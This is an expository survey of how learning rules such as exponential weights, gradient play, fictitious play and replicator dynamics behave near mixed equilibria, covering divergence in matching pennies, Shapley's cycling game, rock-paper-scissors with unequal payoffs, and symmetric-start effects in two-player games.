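Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that the divergence, which never falls, does not level off either. Earlier analyses of exponential weights had put an upper limit on how fast it can rise. They found a lower limit, and concluded that in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, play moves away from equilibrium and towards the boundary. The result holds even when the players use different step sizes and different rules from the same family.

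Cheung gave a short, independent proof for the case of exponential weights in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*. When both players use the same η, the divergence rises each round by an amount of order η² times a variance. This variance measures how much the payoffs of a player's actions differ, weighted by the player's current probabilities and summed over the two players. It is zero only when both players are indifferent between all their actions, which happens only at equilibrium. If the divergence stayed below some limit, play would remain in a region that touches neither the boundary nor the equilibrium. The variance has a positive minimum in that region, so the divergence would eventually pass the limit. The divergence therefore grows without bound, and for any positive threshold, after some round there is always an action with probability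 below it.

The action whose probability nears zero need not be the same each time. Cheung shows that if the equilibrium is unique and fully mixed and the steps are small enough, at least two probabilities fall below every positive threshold infinitely often and also return above a fixed level infinitely often. In matching pennies with step sizes below 1/7, the formula for that level gives 1/7. A matcher who almost never played heads again would lose almost every round to a mismatcher who played heads. But exponential weights with small steps keeps the matcher's long-run average payoff close to zero, the value of the game, so the probability of heads must rise again.

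Both players can also come close to playing a single action at the same time. Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, prove that this happens in zero-sum games, such as rock-paper-scissors, that meet a mild condition. From some starting points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, each player eventually puts almost all their probability on one action. They stay there for a long time, because an action whose probability has fallen to δ needs at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/η rounds to recover. Play eventually moves away because no pure equilibrium exists, but it later approaches such a point again.

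*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that the strategies still go to the boundary when players sample their actions at random, even though the strategies' time averages approach the set of approximate equilibria.

### Expanding areas, and what "chaos" means

In continuous time, the rows and columns of a patch of starting points in score space slide without changing its area. The same would be true in discrete steps if the rows slid first and the columns afterwards. When the players move simultaneously, both slides start from the old position, and in matching pennies one round of exponential weights multiplies a small patch's area by

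1 + 16η²x(1 − x)y(1 − y)

Each step multiplies areas by a factor that is 1 + η² at the centre and approaches 1 near the boundary. In a coordination game with payoffs of +1 and −1, the factor at the centre is 1 − η², so areas shrink.

Cheung and Piliouras (2019) prove a general version in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*. They show that volume grows by a factor of at least 1 + cη² each round in any zero-sum game, except trivial ones in which each player has an action that is best whatever the opponent does. This holds provided that η is small enough and every probability stays above some δ, and the constant c depends on the game and on δ. In their illustration, which uses matching pennies with a step size of 0.1, a small square of starting points around the equilibrium grows and twists into a tornado shape over 3,000 rounds. A second square, slightly off-centre, becomes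 long and thin as it circles the equilibrium.

Expanding volume gives another proof that play leaves the interior. Each score changes by at most a fixed amount per round, so a set of starting points always stays inside a box whose sides grow at a steady rate. The box's volume grows like a power of t, but the set's volume would grow exponentially if it stayed in the interior. The set would eventually outgrow the box, so some of its points must reach a place where a probability is below δ. This conclusion is weaker than Bailey and Piliouras's because it covers only some starting points near any given one, not all of them. But the proof works whether or not the game has a fully mixed equilibrium.

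Cheung and Piliouras call the dynamics "Lyapunov chaotic", meaning that they are sensitive to the starting point. The Lyapunov time is how long a tiny gap between two starting points takes to double. If a set's volume grows exponentially, so must its diameter, which means that some starting points separate exponentially fast. The Lyapunov time is then at most of the order of 1/η². They compare instability to the familiar fact that the weather changes from day to day, and Lyapunov chaos to the less obvious fact that a small error in today's measurements can ruin a forecast.

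This sense of chaos is weaker than the word suggests. The gradient spiral without edges also meets the definition, because with η = 0.05 the gap between any two starting points doubles in about 35 rounds. Yet a simple formula gives its position after any number of rounds, and the gap stays the same fraction of the distance from the centre. The theorem also applies to scores, and only while play remains in the interior. Cheung and Piliouras note that near the boundary an expanding set of scores may correspond to a tiny set of strategies. An observer who knows the starting scores only roughly may become unable to tell how far heads leads tails in score, but still correctly predict that the matcher will almost certainly play heads.

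*The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) uses a different definition of chaos. It studies exponential weights in a large population of drivers who choose between two roads, and proves that Li–Yorke chaos appears when traffic is heavy enough and the equilibrium splits the drivers unequally. Li–Yorke chaos means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that any two of the resulting paths come arbitrarily close again and again but never merge. When the equilibrium splits the drivers equally, heavy traffic produces only a cycle of two alternating states.

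### Do smaller steps help?

For gradient play in matching pennies, we can check whether the spiral is an artefact of large steps by calculating what happens with smaller ones.

| Step size η | Rounds per lap | Growth in distance per lap | Rounds to go from 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32 | 87% | 82 |
| 0.005 | 314 | 6.5% | about 8,050 |
| 0.0005 | 3,142 | 0.63% | about 805,000 |

If the steps are a tenth as long, each lap takes ten times as many rounds and drifts outward roughly a tenth as far, so the players need about a hundred times as many rounds to reach the edge. The reply is therefore right about any fixed number of laps, since small enough steps follow the circle as closely as one likes, but wrong about play that continues indefinitely. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) states that in unconstrained games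 with payoffs linear in each player's strategy, simultaneous gradient steps diverge for every positive constant step size. Cheung likewise says that the errors in exponential weights accumulate however small the steps are.

### Steps that shrink over time

If the step size in round t is η(t), gradient play multiplies the squared distance from the centre by 1 + 16η(t)² in that round. This factor is always greater than one, so no schedule of simultaneous steps can bring the current strategies closer to the centre than they started, at least until they meet an edge, although the schedule does affect how far out they go.

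| Step size in round t | Distance after T rounds, as a multiple of the initial distance | Current strategies before they meet an edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0198 to the power T | spiral outwards exponentially |
| 0.25/√t | √(T + 1) | spiral outwards more and more slowly |
| 0.25/t | rises towards 1.92 | approach a larger circle and keep going round it |

The outcome depends on whether the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. With steps proportional to 1/t the sum is finite, but the players move so slowly that a lap beginning in round 100 ends in about round 53,500. The ordinary time averages do not converge either, because the most recent part of the current lap always accounts for most of the average.

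Steps proportional to 1/√t are the usual compromise. Gidel and colleagues recall that when strategies are bounded, as probabilities are, the averages of gradient play can approach equilibrium at a rate of about 1/√t. They show that without bounds, even the averages diverge when both players update simultaneously with a constant step size. For exponential weights with step size η, Cheung bounds each player's regret per round over T rounds by 2η plus a constant divided by ηT. If η is fixed, this bound never falls below 2η. If the players know T in advance, they can choose η proportional to 1/√T, so that both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√T. If they do not, they can restart with a smaller step each time the number of rounds doubles.

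The current strategies gain nothing comparable. If the players use a gradient step size of 0.25/√T over a long run of T rounds, and start close enough to the centre to avoid the edges, they finish about 1.65 times as far from the centre as they began. For exponential weights with step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, Cheung and Piliouras prove that near any starting point there are others from which the players still leave the interior, if the constant in front of 1/√t is large enough.

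The averages can sometimes converge even if the steps don't shrink. In matching pennies under exponential weights with a constant η, the error in the averages is still proportional to the change in the log-odds divided by T, as in continuous time. The averages therefore converge as long as the log-odds grow more slowly than T, even if they grow without limit. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove this kind of convergence for gradient play in rock-paper-scissors when both players start from the same point. For almost every such starting point, large constant steps keep total regret to the order of √T. In 2025 they left open whether exponential weights with constant steps has a similar guarantee.

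## When does the equilibrium push play away for good?

In matching pennies, play spirals outward because the players adjust in finite steps. If they adjusted continuously, they would circle the equilibrium forever. In some games that are not zero-sum, play moves away from the only equilibrium even in continuous time, and its time averages also fail to converge. Lloyd Shapley published the first example in 1964.

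### Shapley's game

Shapley's game can be written as a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie is the worst outcome for both players. The winner gets 2, the loser gets 1, and both get 0 if they tie.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Paper | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Scissors | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium is again ⅓ on every action, and it pays each player 1. Suppose that the row player shows rock and the column player scissors. The column player is losing and would do better with paper. Once it switches, the row player is losing and would do better with scissors. Each loser in turn moves to the action that beats the winner's, which gives a cycle of six pairs:

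rock–scissors → rock–paper → scissors–paper → scissors–rock → paper–rock → paper–scissors → rock–scissors

The players never tie on this cycle, so each earns 1 or 2 at every step and never less than at the equilibrium.

Under fictitious play, a losing player does not switch actions immediately, because it responds to the opponent's whole history of play. The table shows play starting from rock–scissors, where a player keeps its current action when two scores are tied.

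| Phase | Row, column | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock–scissors | 1 |
| 2 | rock–paper | 3 |
| 3 | scissors–paper | 9 |
| 4 | scissors–rock | 24 |
| 5 | paper–rock | 63 |
| 6 | paper–scissors | 162 |
| 7 | rock–scissors | 414 |
| 8 | rock–paper | 1,056 |

Shapley proved that the phases grow exponentially. Ganzfried ran the procedure for many rounds and confirmed the pattern (*Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, 2022).

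The growth follows from the column player's scores for scissors and paper. These are level when it switches from scissors to paper at the end of phase 1, and level again when it makes the same switch at the end of phase 7. In between, scissors loses 1 to paper in every round in which the row player shows rock or scissors, and gains 2 in every round in which the row player shows paper. The gains and losses must cancel, so

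length of phase 7 = 2 × (phases 5 + 6) − (phases 2 + 3 + 4)

With the numbers in the table, this is 2 × 225 − 36 = 414. The same rule gives the length of each later phase from the lengths of the five before it. In the long run, each phase is about 2.55 times as long as the one before, and each lap of six phases is about 273 times as long as the previous lap.

The latest phase therefore always fills about 61% of the whole record and pulls the averages towards the actions now in use. When the row player switches away from paper, its record is about 85% paper, 13% scissors and 2% rock. When it later switches away from rock, its record is about 85% rock, 13% paper and 2% scissors. Between switches the averages move in a straight line, so the pair of averages traces a six-sided figure called the Shapley polygon. The pair goes round this polygon forever, more slowly each time, and never approaches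 the centre.

Shapley's result does not depend on these payoffs. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) presents a simpler version in which each player gets 1 for one outcome and 0 otherwise, and play again approaches a cycle. The same kind of calculation shows that each phase is about 1.47 times as long as the last. Some starts are exceptions, and *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play: A Decomposition Approach* (2022) explains why equal starts are among them.

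The centre also repels play under the replicator dynamics. As in two-action games, each player's velocity near a fully mixed equilibrium depends only on the other player's position, so the eigenvalues come in pairs, λ and −λ. Unless they are all imaginary, as in zero-sum games, at least one has a positive real part, and play moves away from the equilibrium in that direction. In Shapley's game the eigenvalues are ±0.5 ± 0.29i, so most small deviations eventually grow by a factor of e every two units of time. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, conjecture that an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium of a two-player game can be stable only if the game is zero-sum, up to rescaling payoffs and adding payoffs that do not affect a player's choice.

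### Rock-paper-scissors when wins and losses differ

A single population shows more simply what decides between attraction and repulsion. Imagine a large group whose members meet at random in pairs and play rock-paper-scissors. Each member always plays the same action, and r, p and s are the shares of the group that play rock, paper and scissors. A win pays a, a loss pays −b and a tie pays 0. The shares follow the replicator dynamics, so an action spreads when it earns more than the group's average. (Two players with an equal start obey the same equations.)

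Rock earns a·s − b·p on average, paper a·r − b·s, and scissors a·p − b·r. The group's average payoff is (a − b)(rp + ps + sr).

Near the centre, let u, v and w be the small amounts by which r, p and s differ from ⅓. They add up to zero. The group's average payoff does not change to first order, because rp + ps + sr is at its maximum. This leaves

u′ = ⅓(a·w − b·v)

v′ = ⅓(a·u − b·w)

w′ = ⅓(a·v − b·u)

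Multiplying the three lines by 2u, 2v and 2w and adding them gives the rate of change of the squared distance from the centre, ⅔(a − b)(uv + vw + wu). Since u + v + w = 0, uv + vw + wu equals −½(u² + v² + w²). The squared distance therefore grows at the rate (b − a)/3, and the distance itself at the rate (b − a)/6, which is the real part of the eigenvalues. The imaginary part, (a + b)/(2√3), is the speed of rotation.

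| Win a, loss b | Growth rate (b − a)/6 | Time for one lap near the centre | Distance after one lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | −1/6 | 7.3 | 0.30 times as large |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 10.9 | unchanged |
| 1, 2 | +1/6 | 7.3 | 3.35 times as large |

The linear equations hold only near the centre, but the product rps settles the matter everywhere else:

rate of change of ln(rps) = (a − b)[1 − 3(rp + ps + sr)]

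The term in square brackets is zero at the centre and positive everywhere else. If a exceeds b, the product rises to its maximum and play converges to the centre from every interior starting point. If a equals b, the product is constant and the orbits are closed. If b exceeds a, the product falls to zero and play spirals out to the edges of the triangle of possible shares.

When an action becomes slightly too common, its users meet each other more often and tie. If losses are larger than wins, two members who play different actions lose b − a in total, so ties are better than average and the common action gains from being common. If wins are larger, ties are worse than average and the action becomes less common again. Two separate players of matching pennies get no such feedback from their own strategies.

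Hofbauer and Sigmund report a more general result, which Zeeman proved in 1980. Even if the three wins and three losses all differ, the equilibrium attracts play exactly when the product of the wins exceeds the product of the losses. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, compare two games with similar equilibria. In the first, the wins are 3, 2 and 3, every loss is 1, and the equilibrium probabilities are 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28. In the second, every win is 1, the losses are 3, 2 and 3, and the equilibrium probabilities are 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41. The first equilibrium attracts play and the second repels it, so one can't tell from the equilibrium probabilities alone whether learners will reach them.

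### Twice as long at each corner

With b = 2 and a = 1, once play has come close to the edges, the group is almost entirely rock, then almost entirely paper, then almost entirely scissors, and then rock again.

While nearly everyone plays rock, paper wins 1 from each meeting and scissors loses 2, so paper's share grows at rate 1 and scissors' share shrinks at rate 2. If paper has a share of one in a million when rock takes over, it needs ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 units of time to recover. During that time scissors' share falls by a factor of a million squared. Scissors must grow next, once nearly everyone plays paper, and it needs twice as long to recover.

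| Nearly everyone plays | Share of the next action at the start | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 |
| Paper | 10⁻¹² | 27.6 |
| Scissors | 10⁻²⁴ | 55.3 |
| Rock | 10⁻⁴⁸ | 110.5 |

In general, the next action recovers at rate a while the one after it falls at rate b, so each stay is b/a times as long as the one before. With b = 2 and a = 1, a full lap takes eight times as long as the one before. No real population could follow this path for long, since a share of 10⁻²⁴ means nobody plays the action any more. Hofbauer and Sigmund call a system permanent if every share eventually stays above some fixed level, which protects the actions from extinction through small, rare shocks. They note that in a permanent system the time averages converge to the equilibrium.

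The time averages do not settle when the stays last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because each stay takes up about half of all the time elapsed by the time it ends. At the end of a long stay at rock, the time average is close to 4/7 rock, 2/7 scissors and 1/7 paper. At the end of the next stay, it is close to 4/7 paper, 2/7 rock and 1/7 scissors. Rock's average share keeps swinging between about 14% and 57% indefinitely.

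Those three averages are the corners of a triangle. The best-response dynamics, the continuous form of fictitious play, lead to the same triangle. Let V be the payoff of the best reply to the current shares. While one action remains the best reply, the shares move straight towards it. The action earns 0 against itself, so V moves steadily towards 0, and it continues to do so each time the best reply changes. At the centre all three actions earn (a − b)/3, the smallest value V can take.

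If a exceeds b, V falls to its minimum in finite time, which brings play to the centre. If a equals b, V tends to 0 and play tends to the centre. But if b = 2 and a = 1, V is −⅓ at the centre, and play that starts nearby must move away as V rises towards 0. The points where V is 0 form the triangle, so a member who plays the best reply there earns 0, compared with −⅓ at the equilibrium.

In *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) proved that the time averages of the replicator dynamics and the paths of the best-response dynamics approach the same polygon in this game, in Shapley's game and in James Jordan's three-player matching pennies. In *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009) stated this resemblance rigorously and in general form.

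### Why longer cycles cannot close in on the centre

In both examples the phases grow by a constant factor. Krishna and Sjöström (1995), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that this generally happens when players repeat a fixed cycle in which each uses three or more actions. For almost all payoff tables and starting points, continuous-time fictitious play cannot converge to a mixed equilibrium by repeating such a cycle.

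When a player switches, its old and new actions have equal scores, so each switch gives one linear equation in the phase lengths, as in Shapley's game above. These equations give the phase lengths in one lap as a fixed matrix times those in the lap before. The matrix's eigenvalues determine whether the phases grow.

Krishna and Sjöström prove that the non-zero eigenvalues multiply to 1 if only one player switches at a time. They then count how many of them equal 1. When each player has three or more actions, an odd number of non-zero eigenvalues remain, and these also multiply to 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, so an odd number of the remaining eigenvalues are real. These cannot all be −1, because the product would then be negative, and none of them is 1, because those have already been counted. At least one therefore has a size other than 1, and since the product is 1, some eigenvalue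 must be larger than 1 in size. That eigenvalue dominates after many laps. In Shapley's game with payoffs of 2 and 1, the six eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1, about 273, and a complex pair of size 0.06.

"Almost all" leaves out some familiar games, including zero-sum games, in which fictitious play always converges. Krishna and Sjöström also give an example with an equal start, in which both players cycle through rock, paper and scissors together. They always switch at the same moment, so the product rule fails. The eigenvalues are 0, 1 and (b/a)³, where the cube comes from a factor of b/a at each of the three corners. Play therefore converges as long as losses are no larger than wins.

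### The four-step exception

A cycle in which each player alternates between two actions has four steps, and its phases do not grow. Matching pennies with unequal stakes is an example. The matcher earns 2 more by matching heads than by missing, and 4 more by matching tails. The mismatcher earns 2 more by answering heads with tails than with heads, and 1 more by answering tails with heads than with tails. The example starts when the matcher has just switched to heads and heads leads by 4 in the mismatcher's scores.

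| Matcher, mismatcher | Who switches at the end | Lead to wear down | Speed | Length of phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | mismatcher | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Heads, tails | matcher | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Tails, tails | mismatcher | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tails, heads | matcher | 8 | 2 | 4 |

As a lead in one player's scores shrinks, a lead in the other's grows. In the first phase, for example, heads moves 2 × 2 = 4 ahead in the matcher's scores, and the second phase removes this lead. By the end of the fourth phase, heads is again 4 ahead in the mismatcher's scores, so the next lap is identical. The calculation multiplies by each of the four speeds once and divides by it once, so the speeds cancel whatever their values.

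Every lap takes 9 units of time. The matcher plays heads for 3 of them and the mismatcher for 6, so over a lap they play heads ⅓ and ⅔ of the time, as in the equilibrium. As laps accumulate, each one has less weight in the running averages, which converge to these equilibrium values.

Krishna and Sjöström explain the exception by noting that every two-action game whose only equilibrium is mixed has the same best replies as some zero-sum game. If other actions are available, a four-step cycle can continue only if none of them does better over a lap. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that this happens exactly when the cycle's four action pairs make up the support of a Nash equilibrium (the actions it uses). They also recall Ulrich Berger's result that if one player has two actions and the other any number, almost every path of fictitious play ends at a pure equilibrium or in a four-step cycle.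 Fictitious play therefore always converges in these games.

### Which cycles are stable?

Biggar and Papadimitriou's 2026 paper gives a test for any proposed cycle in a game with any number of players. They represent the game by its preference graph. Each node specifies one definite action for each player, and an arrow joins two nodes that differ in only one player's action. The arrow points to the node that player prefers, and its weight is the player's gain in payoff.

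In Shapley's game, the graph has nine nodes and 18 arrows. Six arrows form the cycle, and the other 12 lead into it from the three ties. Under the best-response dynamics, every switch by a single player follows an arrow, so a repeating pattern of play is a closed walk in the graph.

A walk is stable if it attracts all starts in some open region and those starts share the same long-run proportions. The test for stability begins with the players' scores at the start of a lap. For each arrow, a matrix converts the scores at the start of a phase into the scores at its end, and multiplying these matrices gives the lap matrix. The walk is stable if the lap matrix has a real eigenvalue that exceeds 1 and is larger in absolute value than all the others, and if scores in the proportions of its eigenvector produce the walk, with the phases in the right order and each of positive length. The converse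 also holds, except in borderline cases where a phase has length zero. A four-step cycle fails the test because its lap matrix leaves the relevant scores unchanged, so nearby starts stay on separate loops instead of merging.

The same test works for the replicator dynamics, because Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a walk is stable under them if and only if it is stable under the best-response dynamics. Players switch strategies gradually under the replicator dynamics, rather than abruptly as under the best-response dynamics. But on a stable walk the scores and the lengths of the phases grow without limit, so the gradual switches take up a vanishing part of each phase, and the two paths draw together in proportion. In Shapley's game, players following the replicator dynamics stay near each of the six pairs for longer and longer.

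The stability of some cycles can be determined without eigenvalues. A cycle has no exits if each node's only outgoing arrow leads to the next node on the cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that every cycle with no exits and more than four steps is stable and is an attractor of the replicator dynamics. Being an attractor is stronger than being stable, because it also covers starts in which some actions have probability zero. For a four-step cycle with no exits, the attractor is the whole two-action game that the cycle surrounds, and play inside that game follows closed orbits.

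The proof compares the phases of successive laps. As in the four-step case, the weights of the arrows cancel. But in a longer cycle, an action whose turn has not yet come also falls behind during earlier phases, and this extra deficit takes time to make up, so the phases must grow longer. Only the directions of the arrows matter, so changing the payoffs cannot stabilise the centre unless it reverses a preference. Shapley likewise defined the game by inequalities between payoffs instead of particular numbers.

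A cycle with exits can still be stable. Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 2, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The losing player can improve by switching to either the winning or the tying move, so all six nodes of Shapley's cycle have an exit. The cycle still passes the eigenvalue test, and each lap takes about 2.2 times as long as the last. A single population with these payoffs would converge to the centre.

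The test checks a given walk but does not find one to check. Biggar and Papadimitriou show that the check takes polynomial time, but leave open how hard it is to determine whether a game has any stable cycle. They conjecture that on a stable cycle in a two-player game, the players always take turns switching strategies.

### Repulsion without a cycle

Play that leaves the centre may never settle into a repeating order. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (Sparrow, van Strien and Harris, 2007) varies Shapley's game with a parameter β between −1 and 1. The three actions are arranged in a circle. The first player earns 1 for matching the second player's action and β for playing one step ahead of it. The second player earns 1 for playing one step ahead of the first player's action and loses β for matching it. Setting β = 0 gives the simple version of Shapley's game.

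| β | Typical long-run play |
|---|---|
| below 0.618 | Shapley's six-step cycle |
| 0.618 | converges to the centre, in no regular order |
| 0.618 to 0.915 | erratic switching |
| above 0.915 | a different six-step cycle, with each player trying to stay one ahead of the other |

When β is 0.618, the golden ratio minus one, rescaling one player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum, so play is guaranteed to converge. If β is slightly higher or lower, play no longer converges from typical starts. Between the two critical values, Sparrow and colleagues describe players who switch back and forth between actions a huge number of times. For positive β, even where most starts lead to Shapley's cycle, some exceptional ones lead to the centre or to other periodic orbits.

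## Does it matter whether the two players start alike?

Two results in the previous section had an exception for players who start alike. In rock-paper-scissors with wins of 2 and losses of 1, a single population converges to the centre, but two separate players have a stable six-step cycle. In Shapley's game, fictitious play fails to converge unless the two players start alike. Both exceptions disappear if the players' starting points differ by even one part in a million.

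In an exchange-symmetric game, let x and y be the two players' mixed strategies. Under a rule such as the replicator dynamics, a single function F gives both velocities:

x′ = F(x, y)

y′ = F(y, x)

If x = y, the right-hand sides are equal, so both players move identically and stay equal. This also holds for step-by-step rules if the players use the same step size and break ties in the same way. From an equal start, the pair therefore follows x′ = F(x, x), the equation for one large population whose members meet at random. The population results in the previous section then apply, so two players who begin rock-paper-scissors alike converge to the centre if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts.

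Equal starts are a small part of all possible starts. In a two-action game they form the diagonal of a square, and in rock-paper-scissors they form a two-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space. Two players who choose their starting strategies independently will almost never choose exactly the same one, so it matters how play behaves from nearly equal starts.

### Why differences grow when shared disturbances shrink

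Let u and v be the two players' deviations from a fully mixed equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, each player's velocity depends only on the opponent's deviation. Exchange symmetry makes this dependence the same for both players, so one matrix M describes it:

u′ = Mv

v′ = Mu

Now split the deviations into the part that the players share, m = (u + v)/2, and the difference between them, d = u − v. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

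m′ = Mm

d′ = −Md

The difference between the players follows the same law as the shared part, but with time reversed. So if a shared disturbance shrinks at some rate, a difference grows at the same rate.

Rock-paper-scissors with a win of 2 and a loss of 1 shows why it matters whether the players start alike. Ties are worse than average in this game, so if both players play rock slightly too often, both cut back. If instead player 1 plays rock too often and player 2 plays it too rarely, player 1's rock ties less often, so player 1 plays even more rock and the deviation grows instead of shrinking.

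As shown in the previous section, a shared disturbance grows at the rate (b − a)/6 when a win gives a and a loss gives −b. A difference between the players therefore grows at the rate (a − b)/6. Shapley's game, where the loser gets 1, fits the same formula with b = −1.

| Game | Shared disturbance | Difference | From an equal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 2, loss 1 | −1/6 | +1/6 | converges to the centre |
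| Win 1, loss 1 (zero-sum) | 0 | 0 | circles |
| Win 1, loss 2 | +1/6 | −1/6 | spirals outwards |
| Shapley's game | −1/2 | +1/2 | converges to the centre |

In the first game, suppose the players share a disturbance of 0.1 and differ by one millionth. The linear equations then predict the following sizes.

| Time | Shared disturbance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| 20 | 0.0036 | 0.000028 |
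| 35 | 0.00029 | 0.00034 |
| 60 | 0.0000045 | 0.022 |
| 83 | 0.0000001 | about 1 |

For the first 35 units of time, or nearly five laps, play seems to converge, coming within a few ten-thousandths of the centre. Then the difference between the players' strategies starts to dominate the motion. After about 83 units it is as large as the strategies themselves, and the linear estimate no longer applies. This time is 6 × ln(1,000,000), so starting the players a thousand times closer together would delay the escape by only 41 units.

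In Shapley's game, the same initial difference of one millionth between the players takes only about 28 units of time to have the same effect. If the players start exactly alike, they converge from anywhere in the interior, as a population does.

Under the replicator dynamics, players who start unequal never converge to the centre of either game. Near the centre, the starts that converge form a two-dimensional surface, with one dimension for each shrinking direction. Equal starts fill this surface, so no other nearby start converges. A start further away could converge only by reaching this surface, where the players are identical. But the replicator equations determine the past as well as the future, so players who are identical at one moment must have been identical at every earlier moment.

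The replicator dynamics preserve volume in score space, which leads to a similar conclusion without a linear approximation. If starting points where the two players are alike draw together, as convergence requires, then starting points must spread apart in the remaining directions, which are the differences between the players.

Fixed step sizes make convergence slightly harder. Under exponential weights with wins of 2 and losses of 1, a disturbance shared by both players shrinks near the centre only if the step size η is below 3/7, while a difference between the players grows for every η.

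In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, both rates are zero, so an equal start doesn't help. The players circle or spiral outwards together.

### The anti-coordination game

Two-action games show the same effect with simpler mathematics. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, give the example of two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. Both taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same group. If u and v are the amounts by which their probabilities of choosing "work" differ from ½, the expected payoff is

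1.5 − 2uv

At the centre, where both taxis toss a fair coin, neither can change the payoff by deviating alone, so the centre is an equilibrium. Equal deviations (u = v) lower the payoff and opposite deviations (u = −v) raise it. The centre is therefore the best the taxis can do while they behave identically, but it is a saddle point when their probabilities can differ.

Now let the payoffs be +1 for different actions and −1 for the same action. The replicator equations are

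x′ = −x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

y′ = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2)

and close to the centre they become u′ = −v and v′ = −u. The sum u + v shrinks like e^(−t), and the difference u − v grows like e^t. From an equal start, x′ = −x(1 − x)(4x − 2), which pushes x down when it is above ½ and up when it is below, so both players reach the centre. From any unequal start, the player with the higher initial probability of action 1 ends up playing action 1 and the other ends up playing action 2.

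The time this takes depends on the initial difference δ. If the players start at equal distances on either side of ½, the equations have an exact solution, and the players reach probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after about ln(1/δ) + 0.29 units of time.

| Initial difference δ | Time until the players are at 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.9 |
| 0.0001 | 9.5 |
| 0.000001 | 14.1 |
| 0.000000000001 | 27.9 |

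Players who start close to each other but well away from the centre first approach it and then separate. For example, players who start at 0.8 and 0.799999 come within about 0.001 of the centre before they separate. Their route follows from a conserved quantity, as in matching pennies, but here it is the ratio of x(1 − x) to y(1 − y) rather than the product. Squaring the small gap between their starting points roughly doubles the time before they separate.

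The saddle is typical of potential games, a large class in which a single function describes what each player gains or loses by changing its own action. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that, apart from degenerate cases, every mixed equilibrium of a potential game is a saddle of that function. This again happens because payoffs are linear, so the function has no curvature in any one player's own probabilities. Its curvatures in different directions must therefore add up to zero, with some positive and others negative.

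With more than two players, a shared disturbance can shrink at a different rate than a disagreement grows. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) studies n players who choose among shared resources, such as roads, that become slower as more players use them. If each extra user adds β to a resource's delay, the curvature of the potential is (n − 1)β when all players move together and −β when they move apart. Under gradient play, a shared disturbance therefore shrinks n − 1 times as fast as a disagreement grows. For two players the rates are equal, as in the calculation above.

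Michou and colleagues also propose a remedy. Each player adds to its costs a penalty of strength ρ that pulls its strategy towards the group's average. The penalty vanishes when all players use the same strategy, so it doesn't move the symmetric equilibrium, but it changes the curvature for disagreements from −β to ρ − β. When ρ is greater than β, both curvatures are positive, and Michou and colleagues prove that play converges to the symmetric equilibrium from any start. Players don't have to reveal their strategies, because each can estimate the average from the number of users it sees on its chosen resources. However, all players must adopt the penalty, and a player who does so no longer pursues only its own payoff.

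### Every two-action case

Wang and colleagues determined how exponential weights with a constant step size behaves in all exchange-symmetric two-action games. Let ε₁ be the advantage of action 1 over action 2 when the opponent plays 1, and ε₂ its advantage when the opponent plays 2. If these have opposite signs, the game has a mixed equilibrium in which both players choose action 1 with probability |ε₂|/(|ε₁| + |ε₂|). The players may start on the same side of this probability or on opposite sides.

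| ε₁, ε₂ | Start | Where play converges | Condition on η |
|---|---|---|---|
| both positive or both negative | any | both play the better action; exponentially fast | none |
| −, + (anti-coordination) | opposite sides | one plays 1, the other 2; exponentially fast | none |
| −, + | same side, unequal | one plays 1, the other 2 | none |
| −, + | equal | mixed equilibrium | below 8/(\|ε₁\| + \|ε₂\|) |
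| +, − (coordination) | same side | both play the same action; exponentially fast | none |
| +, − | opposite sides | a pure equilibrium or the mixed one | below 8/(\|ε₁\| + \|ε₂\|) |
| 0, − | any | both play 2; exponentially fast | none |
| 0, + | equal | both play 1 | none |
| 0, + | unequal | an equilibrium in which one plays 1 and the other may mix | none |

The theorem excludes games in which both advantages are zero. It also excludes starting points that give an action probability zero or from which play never moves. The result for games with ε₂ = 0 follows by swapping the names of the actions.

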